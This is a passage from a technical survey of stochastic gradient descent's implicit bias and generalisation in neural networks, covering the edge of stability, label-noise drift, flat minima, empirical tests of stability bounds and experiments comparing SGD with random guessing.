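For SGD, curvature can differ from example to example. Suppose every example has its minimum at w = 0, with average curvature λ and variance s² between examples. If SGD draws batches of B examples at random with replacement, one step multiplies the average of w² by

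(1 − ηλ)² + η²s²/B.

This is below 1 only if

λ + s²/(Bλ) < 2/η.

Variation between examples therefore tightens the limit. For instance, if 10% of the examples have a curvature of 50 and the rest have zero, then λ = 5 and s² = 225.

| Batch size | λ + s²/(Bλ) | Largest stable step size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 5.45 | 0.37 |
| Full training set | 5 | 0.40 |

At η = 0.1, gradient descent could settle at this minimum, but single-example SGD would leave it. Schmid and Murray's equations contain the same effect for any number of parameters. SGD can thus be biased towards solutions that suit all examples about equally well and away from those that are very sharp for a few. This bias does not depend on training time, since a minimum that violates the condition is unstable from the start.

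### The edge of stability

Networks often train at this limit. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness during full-batch gradient descent. It tended to rise while it was below 2/η, which they call progressive sharpening. In a deep convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with extremely small steps, it rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,228. Gradient descent would have needed a step size below 0.0009 to stay below the limit on that path.

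With ordinary step sizes, the sharpness reaches 2/η and then hovers at or just above it. In a small network trained with η = 0.01, the sharpness rose to 200, and the parameters began to oscillate in the sharpest direction. The oscillations grew until the loss spiked about 215 steps later, but training did not diverge, and the loss kept falling unevenly. In another run, cutting the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 made the sharpness rise again until it reached the new limit, which shows that the step size had been holding it down.

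The modified loss does not describe this regime. For a quadratic with ηλ = 2.5, gradient descent multiplies w by −1.5 at each step and diverges, while the modified flow multiplies it by 0.004 over the same time. *On a continuous time model of gradient descent dynamics and instability* (2023) reports a similar failure in a small network, where the modified flow predicted that the loss would fall at points where gradient descent increased it.

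Damian and colleagues explained in 2023 why the oscillations stay bounded. Let x be the displacement in the sharpest direction and S the sharpness. When S exceeds 2/η, each step reverses x and makes it slightly larger. An oscillation of size x raises the average loss by Sx²/2, so training moves towards lower S. If ordinary training raises the sharpness at a rate p, and the restoring effect has strength q, then S changes by about

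η(p − qx²/2)

per step. The two effects balance when x² averages 2p/q. The continuous-time model in *Edge Flow* (2026) gives the size of the oscillation its own equation. This lets it reproduce the way the sharpness overshoots 2/η and swings back when training first reaches the edge.

With SGD, the sharpness levels off below 2/η. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain this by adding gradient noise of variance σ² to Damian and colleagues' model. Noise alone would make x² grow at every step. For x² to stay at 2p/q, the steps must shrink existing displacements a little, which requires a sharpness below 2/η by

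ηqσ²/(4p).

Smaller batches give noisier gradients, so training with them should end at lower sharpness. On 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01, where 2/η = 200, a fully connected network settled at a sharpness of 208 with full-batch training and 191 with batches of 50. For a convolutional network, the values were 202 and 131. As batch size increased, the gap shrank somewhat faster than the predicted 1/B. The formula predicts the absolute size of the gap less reliably, because that size is sensitive to how one measures p.

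Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that a different quantity, "batch sharpness", does settle around 2/η for SGD at every batch size they tried. Batch sharpness is the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, averaged with more weight on batches with large gradients. For single-example batches in the table above, it is 50, although the average curvature is only 5.

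They also separate two kinds of oscillation. Gradient noise makes SGD jitter even in very flat regions, so jitter alone doesn't show that the step size is limiting the curvature. They tested this by suddenly increasing the step size. Before batch sharpness had reached 2/η, the jitter grew, but afterwards the same change made the parameters leave the region.

### What this does to the stability bounds

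The convex stability proof requires η ≤ 2/β, where β is an upper bound on the curvature of every example's loss. At the edge of stability, the average loss over all examples has a curvature of about 2/η, so η is at or beyond the largest value the proof allows. Under SGD the average loss has lower curvature, but η still reaches this limit if batch sharpness equals 2/η. Batch sharpness is a weighted average, so at least one batch, and therefore at least one example, must then have a curvature of 2/η or more. The strongly convex theorem requires η ≤ 1/β, and such a step size is at least twice that limit.

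Neural network losses are not convex, so these proofs would not apply anyway. But in the proof for non-convex losses, the distance between two runs can grow by a factor of 1 + ηβ per step, which is at least 3 at the edge of stability. In practice the oscillations stay bounded because the curvature falls when they become large. A smoothness constant does not describe this effect because it only limits the curvature. Tuci and colleagues' bound avoids the problem by covering the whole set of points that training visits.

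### Drift after the training loss reaches zero

Once SGD fits the training data exactly, it keeps moving only if its gradients stay noisy. The standard case in theory is label noise, a new random error added to the label each time SGD uses an example. Blanc and colleagues showed in 2020 that this noise moves the parameters along the set of solutions towards lower curvature. Damian, Ma and Lee proved in 2021 that SGD with label noise approaches stationary points of the loss plus a curvature penalty. In 2022, Li, Wang and Arora described the movement over about 1/η² steps, where η is the step size.

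The model uvx shows how this works. By the identity that Aladrah and colleagues derived for such models, an SGD step on the example x = 1, y = 1 with prediction error e multiplies u² − v² by

1 − η²e².

The sign of the error does not matter, so random errors don't cancel. If the label is randomly 1.5 or 0.5, e² stays near 0.25 even when uv = 1. With η = 0.01, SGD then moves along the solutions approximately as follows.

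| Steps | u | v | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 9.1 |
| 50,000 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| 100,000 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| 200,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The drift takes 100 times as many steps when the step size is ten times smaller. Averaging the noise over batches of 100 also makes the drift 100 times slower.

Schmid and Murray's extra loss term gives the general version. With squared loss, single-example batches and small steps, label noise of variance σ² spreads the runs with a variance of about ησ²/2 in every curved direction. The runs therefore drift towards lower values of a penalty equal to ησ²/4 times the sum of the curvatures. Because the penalty and the size of each step are both proportional to η, the drift per step is proportional to η².

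On this account, longer training can make the solution simpler, even though the stability bounds grow with training time. In a diagonal linear network, the drift penalises the absolute values of the weights, which leads to sparse solutions. Li, Wang and Arora used this to prove that SGD with label noise can recover a sparse rule from a number of examples that grows only logarithmically with the number of input features.

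The solution is not necessarily the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm, because the penalty on each weight is also proportional to the average square of its input. In the earlier example, x = (3, 4) with y = 10, very small starting values led to (0, 2.5). Label noise leads to (3.33, 0), which is just as sparse but gives different predictions on new inputs.

The drift also requires noise that never stops. A wrong label that stays the same throughout training is not enough, because the gradient on that example is zero once the network has memorised it. Ordinary sampling noise also disappears at an exact fit, as in Pesme and colleagues' model. The theory therefore describes long training with fresh noise, and it gives no reason to expect every network to keep improving after it reaches zero training loss.

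### Do flat solutions generalise better?

The traditional argument for flatness, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber made in 1997, is based on description length. At a flat minimum, small changes to the parameters barely change the loss, so the parameters can be specified with less precision. The network then has a shorter description, which suggests less overfitting. Interest in flatness revived in 2017, when Keskar and colleagues reported that large batches led to sharper minima and worse test results.

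Dinh and colleagues objected the same year that sharpness depends on how the network is parameterised. In a network with two layers of rectified linear units, multiplying the first layer's weights by 10 and dividing the second layer's by 10 changes the sharpness but leaves every prediction the same. In the model uvx, the solutions (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both predict x, but their sharpness is 2 and about 100 respectively. The drift in the table above likewise reduced the sharpness from 9.1 to 2.0 without any lasting effect on the predictions.

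One reply is to measure flatness in a way that rescaling does not affect. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) replaces ordinary distances between parameter settings with distances based on the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change when the parameters do. Relative flatness instead multiplies curvatures by the size of the corresponding weights. In the model uvx, the curvature in the direction of u is v², and multiplying it by u² gives u²v², which equals 1 at every solution.

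This restores the link between flatness and predictions but weakens the link to SGD, because the limit of 2/η and the label-noise penalty both involve ordinary curvature, which rescaling changes. In simple models, however, the drift removes most of this difficulty. It first makes u and v equal in size, so that the sharpness becomes 2|uv|, which depends only on the function. With many inputs, the drift can then lower the sharpness further only by changing the function, which is how it produces sparse solutions in diagonal networks.

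Flatness also predicts test error inconsistently, even when rescaling the weights doesn't affect the measure. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained several kinds of image network with and without weight decay, data augmentation and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method designed to find flat minima. The regularised networks often ended at sharper minima but still did better on new data. Even SAM frequently increased the measured sharpness. In small artificial tasks, classes that lay closer together produced sharper minima, although the networks made no mistakes on new data.

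These comparisons weaken the case for implicit regularisation less than they may seem to. Among the networks trained without explicit regularisation, flatter minima still correlated with smaller generalisation gaps. Differences in training loss may also explain part of the result. Cohen and colleagues point out that with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, curvature falls as a network becomes more confident on its training examples. Weight decay and augmentation limit that confidence, so they can raise the measured sharpness without making the learned function worse. But if sharpness can rise or fall for such reasons, its value alone is a poor guide to test error.

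Staying at the edge of stability also helps networks learn some training examples more than others, and the limit on sharpness can speed up the memorisation of wrong labels. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, trained networks to tell cars from trucks and split each run in two when it reached the edge. One copy kept its step size and stayed there. The other halved its step size, which doubled the limit on sharpness and moved training away from the edge for a while. With squared loss, the copy at the edge learned unusual and mislabelled examples faster, and typical and borderline ones more slowly. With cross-entropy, only the mislabelled examples benefited, because their gradients stayed large after the network had learned the others.

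## Tests of the bounds on trained neural networks

The stability theorems bound how far two training runs can drift apart when their training sets differ in one example. Researchers can also measure this drift by training a network on each set. Other experiments test whether the bounds change with the factors that affect the generalisation gap in practice, such as wrong labels, more data and longer training.

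### Two networks trained on almost the same data

Hardt and colleagues removed a random example from a training set, then made a second training set by replacing another example with it. They trained the same network on both sets with the same random seed. They measured the distance between the two networks' parameters every 100 steps and recorded the training and test errors once per epoch.

| Data | Network | Training |
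|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer | Batches of 60 |
| CIFAR-10 | Three convolutional layers | Constant step sizes, no weight decay, dropout or data augmentation |
| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories) | AlexNet, a larger convolutional network | With dropout, data augmentation and other regularisation |
| Penn Treebank (929,000 words of text for training) | Two-layer LSTM, which reads one word at a time | Batches of 20, no dropout |

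The distance grew sublinearly with the number of steps, even where the theory allows exponential growth. With η = 0.1 and β = 1, the non-convex recursion would allow a small separation to grow almost 14,000-fold between one measurement and the next. Hardt and colleagues concluded that their bounds are pessimistic.

Halving the step size η roughly halved the generalisation gap, most clearly on CIFAR-10. The convex bound, 2L²ηK, is also proportional to the step size, although the training losses of these networks are not convex. However, the runs compared had equal length, and a run with smaller steps has usually fitted the training data less closely by the same epoch, so the result does not show that smaller steps give a smaller gap at the same training error.

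The parameter distance and the generalisation gap often rose together. This is only weak evidence that one causes the other, because both start near zero and tend to grow during training anyway.

An experiment with AlexNet more directly tested the non-convex proof, which relies on SGD encountering the differing example late. The two networks moved much further apart when Hardt and colleagues placed that example at the start of every epoch rather than at the end. In another ImageNet experiment, network size affected the gap much less than step size did, which fits a bound that does not contain the number of parameters.

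We can learn little about the role of n from these experiments, because each kept the amount of data fixed. Karp (2020), in *On the Algorithmic Stability of SGD in Deep Learning*, varied it from 15,000 to 50,000 examples. The network was a ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, and the data were CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Karp switched off every source of randomness in the graphics processors and, for each size, trained 40 pairs of networks for 100,000 steps. Karp estimated uniform stability as the largest change in cross-entropy on any test example. This estimate can only be too low, because the definition of uniform stability covers every possible pair of training sets.

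Karp first tried the method on logistic regression. The gap, the estimated stability constant and the parameter distance all fell slightly faster than 1/n, so the method can detect stability where it exists. The neural networks behaved differently. With the number of steps fixed, the convex theorem predicts that the stability constant will fall by 70% between 15,000 and 50,000 examples. Karp's fitted curves give much smaller reductions:

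| Setting | Fall in the cross-entropy gap | Fall in the estimated stability constant |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 19% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, no momentum | 44% | none |
| CIFAR-10, momentum of 0.9 | 34% | 18% |

As the amount of data increased, the distance between the parameters did not fall fast enough to explain the gap either, and over some ranges it grew. This is a problem for most of the proofs about SGD, which bound the parameter distance and then convert it into a difference in loss.

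Two networks can be closely related even when their parameters are far apart. On SVHN, Karp found that accuracy did not drop anywhere on the straight line between the two sets of parameters. On CIFAR-10, accuracy dropped slightly without momentum and substantially with it. Karp suggests that future proofs should not rely on the parameters being close together.

The results are not evidence against on-average stability. Karp looked for the largest change on any test example, whereas on-average stability involves only the average change on the example that was swapped.

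### Random labels

A more basic objection to uniform stability comes from experiments with random labels. In 2016, Zhang and colleagues, including Hardt and Recht, replaced all the training labels in CIFAR-10 with random ones, so there was no relationship between images and labels to learn. They left the training settings unchanged. The table gives accuracies without data augmentation or weight decay. Inception is a convolutional network, and batch normalisation rescales the signals inside it.

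| Network | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 100% | 82.00% | 100% | 10.12% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

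The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly but did no better than guessing on new pictures. Zhang and colleagues also trained a larger version of Inception on about a million ImageNet pictures with random labels from 1,000 categories. It reached a training accuracy of 95.2%, even though they had not adjusted any settings for this task.

Uniform stability does not depend on the actual labels, so it cannot give a useful bound for networks that fit arbitrary labels, as these do. If each mistake counts as a loss of 1, Inception's gap on random labels means that ε is at least about 0.90. The same ε applies to the true labels, where the gap is only 0.14. A sharper proof could not bring the bound below about 0.90, because ε itself is at least that large.

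A network trained for less time might fit the true labels but be unable to memorise random ones. The range of training times that would allow this is narrow, since Zhang and colleagues found that random labels increased the training time only by a small constant factor.

They called the earlier non-convex analysis "rather pessimistic" because it allowed only a very few passes over the data. They also concluded that real networks are not uniformly stable over many passes, and that progress would therefore require a weaker definition of stability.

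Weight decay improves the stability bounds in theory, but it does not necessarily prevent a network from fitting random labels. Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted them perfectly with weight decay. AlexNet did not, which suggests that the effect depends on the network.

Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the labels. The networks fitted the whole training set at every level of noise, but the test error rose steadily towards 90% as the noise increased. A useful bound therefore has to change with the labels even when the network, the training settings and the final training error stay the same.

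### Bounds that rise while the error levels off

Valle-Pérez and Louis judged families of bounds by whether they follow the test error when the data, the network or the training method changes. Most stability bounds follow it poorly as training time increases, because they grow with the number of steps, whereas test error usually levels off or improves. Valle-Pérez and Louis criticise even Zhou, Liang and Zhang's bound for this, although it grows only logarithmically.

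A rising upper bound is consistent with a constant gap, but it does not explain why the gap stopped growing. As with the worst-case lower bounds, the hardest problem can be different at each training time. Valle-Pérez and Louis describe the same effect in VC bounds as the training set grows. At each training set size, the bound follows the highest of many learning curves, so it need not have the shape of any of them.

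The criticism is also more convincing for bounds on the error rate than for bounds on the loss. In Soudry and colleagues' network, the validation loss more than doubled between epochs 50 and 4,000 while the validation error fell, so some growth in a bound on the cross-entropy loss is justified. But a bound proportional to the number of epochs would have grown 80-fold over the same period.

Valle-Pérez and Louis propose a bound for two-class problems that does not contain the training time. Let P be the probability that a network with random weights happens to give the correct label to all n training examples. If one picks a network at random from those that fit the data, its error rate is, with high probability, at most about

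1 − exp(−ln(1/P)/n),

ignoring small terms. With n = 10,000 and P = e^(−1000), this is 9.5%. For random labels, P is on average 2⁻ⁿ, which gives 50%, the error rate of guessing. The bound can therefore separate true labels from random ones.

In more than 1,000 experiments with 19 types of network and five image datasets, the bound was non-vacuous and followed the error well as the data and the network changed. But the proof assumes that the network is picked at random from those that fit the training data, which is not how SGD works, and the researchers had to approximate P. The bound also cannot reflect differences between training methods.

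### Bounds that grow with more data

After the random-label experiments, many researchers turned to bounds based on the weights of the trained network. These bounds can be larger when labels are wrong, because a network may need larger weights to memorise wrong labels. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) tested whether such bounds also improve with more data.

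In one experiment, fully connected networks were trained on between 128 and 32,768 MNIST examples, using SGD with a batch size of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1. Training stopped once the score for the correct class was at least 10 higher than any other score on 99% of the training examples. As the number of training examples n increased, test error fell like n^(−0.43), or about 11-fold over the whole range. Two leading generalisation bounds rose at least as fast as n^0.68, or at least about 43-fold.

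The bounds are proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, but they also depend on the distance of the weights from their starting values and the product of the layers' spectral norms (the most each layer can stretch its input). The distance grew at least as fast as n^0.4 and the product grew roughly like n, so the bounds increased with more data despite the 1/√n factor. Networks trained from the same starting point on two separate datasets also ended further apart when the datasets were larger. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, so the growth is not universal.

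Nagarajan and Kolter then proved that, for some problems, no better measure of the weights could fix this type of bound. Their proof applies to bounds based on uniform convergence, which requires the training error and the population error to be close for every model in a class at once. The result holds even for the smallest useful class, which contains only the models that training produces on typical datasets.

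In their main example, each input has a few coordinates that carry the label and a very large number of coordinates that contain only noise. One step of gradient descent from zero adds up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label of 1 or −1. The resulting classifier gives the following approximate scores, where a positive total means a correct prediction:

| Example | Score from the signal | Score from the noise | Total |
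|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Training example | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 | −28 |

The classifier gets almost every new example right, but gets every example wrong in a copy of the training set with the noise reversed. The noise is symmetric, so this reversed dataset is exactly as likely as the original. A uniform convergence bound has to cover both the classifier and the reversed dataset, so it must be at least as large as the gap between the classifier's 100% error on that dataset and its almost 0% error on the population, which is close to 1.

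A trained network behaved similarly. Nagarajan and Kolter placed two classes on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions and trained a network with 100,000 hidden units to tell them apart. With n training points, test error fell roughly as 1/√n. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all the moved points. The learned boundary was accurate in most places but bulged around each training point.

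Stability compares two classifiers whose training sets differ in one example, so it does not require the classifier to do well on the reversed dataset. In the linear problem, an example scores about 36 if it was in the training set and about 4 if it was not. The prediction is correct either way, so on-average stability, measured by counting mistakes, is close to zero and correctly implies a small generalisation gap.

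Uniform stability fails here too, because it must hold for every possible test example. The noise-reversed copy of a training example scores −28 if the original was in the training set and about 4 if it was not, so ε is 1. Nagarajan and Kolter mention algorithmic stability as a promising alternative to uniform convergence, but their example supports only the versions of stability that average over the data.

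Their theorem also does not rule out one-sided bounds, which limit only how far the test error can exceed the training error. In the example, the classifier has a higher error on the reversed dataset than on the population, and a one-sided bound does not limit a gap in that direction. They note, however, that existing techniques are hard to make one-sided.

### Certifying stability for a particular training set

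On-average stability differs between true and random labels because it equals the expected generalisation gap. Valle-Pérez and Louis note that some bounds on it, including Zhou, Liang and Zhang's, also vary with label noise. Zhou, Liang and Zhang's bound applies only when the step size shrinks rapidly.

In *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026) calculate stability for the specific training set used. At each training step, their method computes a range for every parameter that contains the parameter's value even if up to k training examples had been replaced by any others. For instance, if a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and its input is 2, their product lies between 1.8 and 2.2. After training, the same arithmetic gives a range for the loss on each validation example. The replacements could have changed that loss by at most the width of the range.

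A result for one training set does not by itself limit the expected gap, because other training sets could be less stable. The method therefore repeats the calculation for many values of k. It multiplies the limit for k replacements by e^(−βk), where β is now a constant chosen by the user and not the smoothness constant, and takes the largest result. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected gap is then at most this value times

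exp(β√(n ln(1/δ)/2) + nβ²/8).

With the default choice β = 1/√n and δ = 0.05, this correction is about 3.9 for any n. The proof does not require convexity, smoothness or shrinking steps.

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker used small networks. For MNIST, they reduced each picture to 50 numbers and trained a network with one hidden layer of 16 units, or just over 800 weights, to separate odd digits from even ones. They used 500 training examples and up to 1,000 steps. For ImageNet pictures and for tweets, they trained similar small networks on features from a larger model, whose weights stayed fixed. Calculating a bound from 100 values of k took 2 to 3.5 seconds for runs of 100 steps.

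They report bounds "orders of magnitude tighter" than those from other methods that give a real guarantee. By contrast, numerical estimates of Kuzborskij and Lampert's bound repeatedly fell below the true gap on a small artificial dataset, so the estimates failed as upper bounds. Valle-Pérez and Louis had earlier called published values of the same bound "remarkably tight".

The new guarantees still have a high minimum. Let M be the difference between the largest and smallest loss the method allows for. With 1,000 validation examples, 100 values of k and the default settings, the allowance for sampling error alone contributes 0.019M, which the correction raises to about 0.075M. Testing the finished network on the same 1,000 examples would estimate its population risk to within about 0.04M with 95% confidence. The certificate instead bounds the average gap over training sets, and it is not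 a more efficient way to find out how well a particular network works.

The bounds also become looser with more layers and more training steps. The method treats each parameter as if it could vary independently within its range, so the ranges become wider than necessary as training continues. A bound can therefore grow with training time even if the network's true stability does not change. Larger batches and stricter gradient clipping reduce this effect.

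Random labels remain an obstacle because the replacement examples may have any label. If training fits every example exactly and a test picture is swapped into the training set, the network will predict whatever label the picture was given, right or wrong. The bound is then vacuous, as it is for uniform stability. The method can therefore give useful guarantees only for training that does not memorise individual examples, which excludes the networks in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

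## Experiments that separate the optimiser from the architecture

Valle-Pérez and Louis's bound assumes that training picks at random among the networks that fit the data. If that were nearly true, the preference for simple solutions would come from the architecture, and SGD would just be a fast way to find a typical solution. Researchers test this by removing parts of SGD, such as its noise or its gradients, and checking whether the networks still generalise well.

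### Simple functions first

Networks trained by SGD learn simple functions before complicated ones. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained networks on two-class tasks without explicit regularisation and compared them throughout training with a linear classifier. The tasks included separating the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 in MNIST and animals from objects in CIFAR-10.

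Comparing accuracies would not be enough, because two equally accurate classifiers can get different examples right. They used mutual information instead. Let Y be the correct label, F the network's prediction and L the linear classifier's prediction. I(F; Y) measures how much F reveals about the label, and I(F; Y | L) measures how much it adds for someone who already knows L. The difference,

μ = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L),

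is the part of the network's performance that the linear classifier accounts for. Suppose both classifiers are right on 80% of examples and the two labels are equally common. If they always make the same prediction, the linear classifier accounts for all of the network's performance. If their mistakes are unrelated, it accounts for only 34%.

Early in training, μ stayed close to I(F; Y) until the network was about as good as the linear classifier. At that point, in a task that split CIFAR-10 into its first five and last five classes, the linear classifier accounted for 80% of the network's performance, compared with 31% for an equally accurate random classifier. Afterwards μ levelled off, and it did not fall significantly even when training continued until the network fitted every example. The network kept what it had learned from the simple rule while it memorised the remaining examples,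 which may be one reason long training often does little harm.

These experiments use only SGD, so they do not show which part of the training procedure is responsible. In least squares, gradient descent without noise also fits the steep directions first.

### Full-batch training

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, removed minibatch sampling noise by computing every gradient on the full training set. They trained a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters, on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. In the table, each full-batch row includes the changes from the rows above it.

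| Training | Steps | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Ten times as many epochs, new step-size schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Gradient penalty, doubled step size | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Penalty computed on blocks of 32 pictures | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Longer training and clipping closed 18.4 percentage points of the 20.3-point gap between full-batch training and SGD. Most of the original gap was therefore a failure to optimise, because 300 steps were too few and larger steps made training unstable. With clipping, full-batch training reached about the same training loss as SGD but still made more mistakes on new images.

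The penalty closed the rest of the gap between full-batch training and SGD once the step size was doubled. Smith and colleagues derived this penalty for SGD as the average squared gradient over batches, computed here on fixed blocks of images. Adding it to SGD made little difference (95.81%), as one would expect if SGD already applies it implicitly. Random batches were thus unnecessary, but the preference for small batch gradients that theory attributes to them accounted for almost two percentage points of accuracy. Simple artificial noise did not have the same effect, since full-batch training with the original settings reached 61% with noise added to the gradient and 79% with noise that multiplied it.

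The full-batch runs in the table still used random flips and crops of the pictures. Geiping and colleagues removed this last source of noise by training on ten fixed altered copies of each picture, made in advance. Full-batch training then reached 95.11%, against 95.20% for SGD. Without any altered copies, full-batch training reached 89.17% and retuned SGD reached 90.07%. The main recipe also matched or beat SGD on three deeper networks but was half a percentage point worse on VGG-16.

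This result is not limited to small datasets, but it covers only one image task, and the training still follows gradients from a standard starting point. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang and colleagues trained another image network, VGG13, with 11 gradient methods and two methods that do not use gradients. The networks trained by all 13 methods generalised far better than a linear model. However, methods that improve a network step by step may favour similar solutions even if they choose their steps differently.

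### Guessing the weights

A more radical test replaces the optimiser with random guessing. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) drew every weight at random between −1 and 1, and redrew them all until the network classified every training example correctly. They call this "guess and check". They used a LeNet, a small convolutional network, with just over 10,000 parameters, and trained it to distinguish pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10 using 2 to 32 examples.

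The networks found by guessing did about as well on new pictures as those trained by SGD at a similar training loss. The architecture did not guarantee this result, because the same network can fit the training set and misclassify 10,000 test pictures. Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, which is that among the weight settings that fit the data, those that generalise well take up much more space than those that do not. SGD would then find solutions that generalise well simply because most of the solutions that fit the data do.

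Guessing becomes impractical with more data. If each guessed network labelled examples by coin flip, finding one that fit 32 examples would take about four billion guesses. Chiang and colleagues also acknowledged that SGD would do much better than guessing if they compared networks without matching their losses, because guessing mostly finds networks with higher loss.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a further problem with the comparison. Drawing weights between −1 and 1 makes a network's outputs very large. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, its loss and gradients are tiny, so SGD almost stops before it can move the boundary between the classes away from the examples. The scale of the weights does not affect guessing, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number does not change the class these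 networks predict.

Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 LeNets to tell 0 from 7 using 16 MNIST examples. They compared SGD with guessing, which draws random weights until a network fits the training data. With the original initialisation, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new digits and guessing averaged 82.8%. With standard initialisation, SGD reached 96.3%, making less than a quarter as many mistakes as guessing. When they started SGD from guessed networks that already fitted the data, it improved almost all of them.

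They also varied the size of the network. Making it wider improved SGD but left guessing about the same, so the benefit of width came from the optimiser. Making it deeper hurt guessing and either hurt SGD or left it unchanged. They attribute the effect of depth to the architecture, but their training sets were too small to show what happens with thousands of examples.

### How closely SGD resembles random sampling

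Average accuracy is a coarse way to compare SGD with random sampling. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared how often each method finds a given function. They treated two networks as the same function if they gave the same label to every training and test example. With two classes and 100 test examples, there are about 10³⁰ ways to label the test set.

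Each experiment trained between 10,000 and a million networks from different random starts and counted how often each function appeared. It then estimated how often each function would appear if weights were sampled at random and only the networks that fit the training set were kept. This is the function's Bayesian posterior probability, with the prior given by untrained networks with random weights. Sampling weights until a network fit the training set was impractical, so the experiments approximated this probability using a Gaussian process, which describes the outputs of a random network exactly only when its layers are infinitely wide.

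The two probabilities correlated strongly for fully connected, convolutional and LSTM networks, on datasets that included MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and film reviews. Under random sampling, the probabilities of functions that fit the data varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and both methods favoured the same small group of simple functions with low test error. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the architecture is the main source of this preference, and that the optimiser, batch size and step size have smaller effects.

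Those smaller differences could still affect accuracy considerably. If SGD found the best function in 50% of runs and random sampling found it in 5%, the two values would look close on a scale that covers many powers of ten. The main experiments also stopped training at the first epoch with no training errors, so they provide little evidence about what SGD does over many further epochs.

### More data and wider networks

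Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, measured random sampling and gradient training separately on up to 600 examples in ten classes. Random guessing would almost never find a network that fits 600 examples, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics. It changes a few weights at a time and keeps estimating how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. The algorithm is less likely to accept a move to a more common combination, which pushes it towards rare ones, including networks that fit every training example. The longest run took 645 hours.

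Every weight was either −1 or 1, which made the counting possible. The table gives the accuracy on new pictures for a network of about 76,000 weights. The "random" column gives the most common accuracy among all networks that fit the training set. Both kinds of gradient training used Adam.

| Data | Training examples | Random | Full batch | Small batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
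| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

The architecture already strongly favours functions that generalise. A typical random network that fits 600 MNIST digits classifies 75% of new digits correctly, while guessing gets 10%. Gradient training adds another 7 to 14 percentage points. Noise from small batches does not explain this gain, because full-batch training did better than small batches in 16 of the 18 comparisons across three networks.

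Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as the data grow. It was smaller at 600 examples than at 30 in every case, but between 300 and 600 the advantage of small-batch training grew slightly in three of six cases. Measuring the advantage in percentage points also makes it look smaller as accuracies approach 100%. On MNIST, the typical random network in the table made 1.7 times as many mistakes as the full-batch one at 30 examples and 2.2 times as many at 600. On Fashion-MNIST, this ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. These mixed results make it hard to predict what would happen with all 60,000 MNIST examples.

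Some evidence from larger training sets favours the architecture. Yang, Zhang and colleagues used a related method on networks with up to a million parameters in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (2025). Typical networks with low training loss generally did better than those found by SGD. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), Fan, Sandlund and Ko suggest why the amount of data matters. A network trained on all of MNIST also fits any 1% of it, but training on that 1% never finds such a good solution. They argue that good solutions take up a small share of the solution space when there is little data, and that more data increase this share by ruling out other solutions.

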